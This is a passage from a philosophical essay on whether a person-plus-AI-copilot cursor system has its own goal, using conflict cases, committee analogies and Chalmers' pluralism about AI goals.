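Even if all this research succeeds and the observer has a complete and correct thought log for each component, the logs won't show how to weigh the components' values against each other. Suppose the screen also offers a film that each component values almost as highly as its own favourite. The pair wants chess if only the person's values count, the message if only the copilot's count, and the film if both count equally. Similarly, two committees with identical members can have different aims if one decides by majority and the other gives its chair the final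 say.

The company's software contains a rule for turning the person's signal and the copilot's prediction into a movement, but that rule determines only what the pair does. On conflict trials it takes the cursor to the message 70% of the time. One observer can say that the copilot usually decides, and another that the person decides but the equipment usually fails. The code fits both descriptions because it doesn't specify which outcomes count as failures. The person and the company could agree on a standard, for example that the person's spoken word is final. Selections that contradicted what the person said would then be errors by that standard. If they never made such an agreement, an observer cannot find one by examining the components more closely.

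Someone else might conclude from the same facts that there is no need to attribute a goal to the pair. In a tug-of-war, each team's goal and how hard it pulls explain where the rope goes, without a further goal belonging to the two teams and the rope together. If the person's goal, the copilot's goal and the software explain every movement of the cursor, saying that the pair has a goal may add as little as saying that the lectern wants to stay put. On this view, the question of which rival goal the pair really has is settled, because the pair has no goal.

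This seems right about a pair that is mostly in conflict, but it doesn't follow for every pair, because explaining something through its parts doesn't always make an explanation of the whole redundant. Chalmers defends a similar pluralism about AI systems. We may predict a system's behaviour better from its algorithms, but see generalisations in terms of its goals that are hard to see in the algorithms. A list of the actor's and the critic's goals, for example, would leave out that the whole program acts as if it were maximising reward.

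The observer could therefore check whether anything about the pair stays the same when its parts change. Suppose the company replaces the copilot and a surgeon improves the implant, so the person now does much more of the steering. If the pair still finds the sister's messages, saying that the pair is trying to open them captures something that separate accounts of the old and new arrangements would leave out. If each new copilot instead favours a different item, and the cursor goes to that item, the observer learns more by describing the person and the copilot separately.
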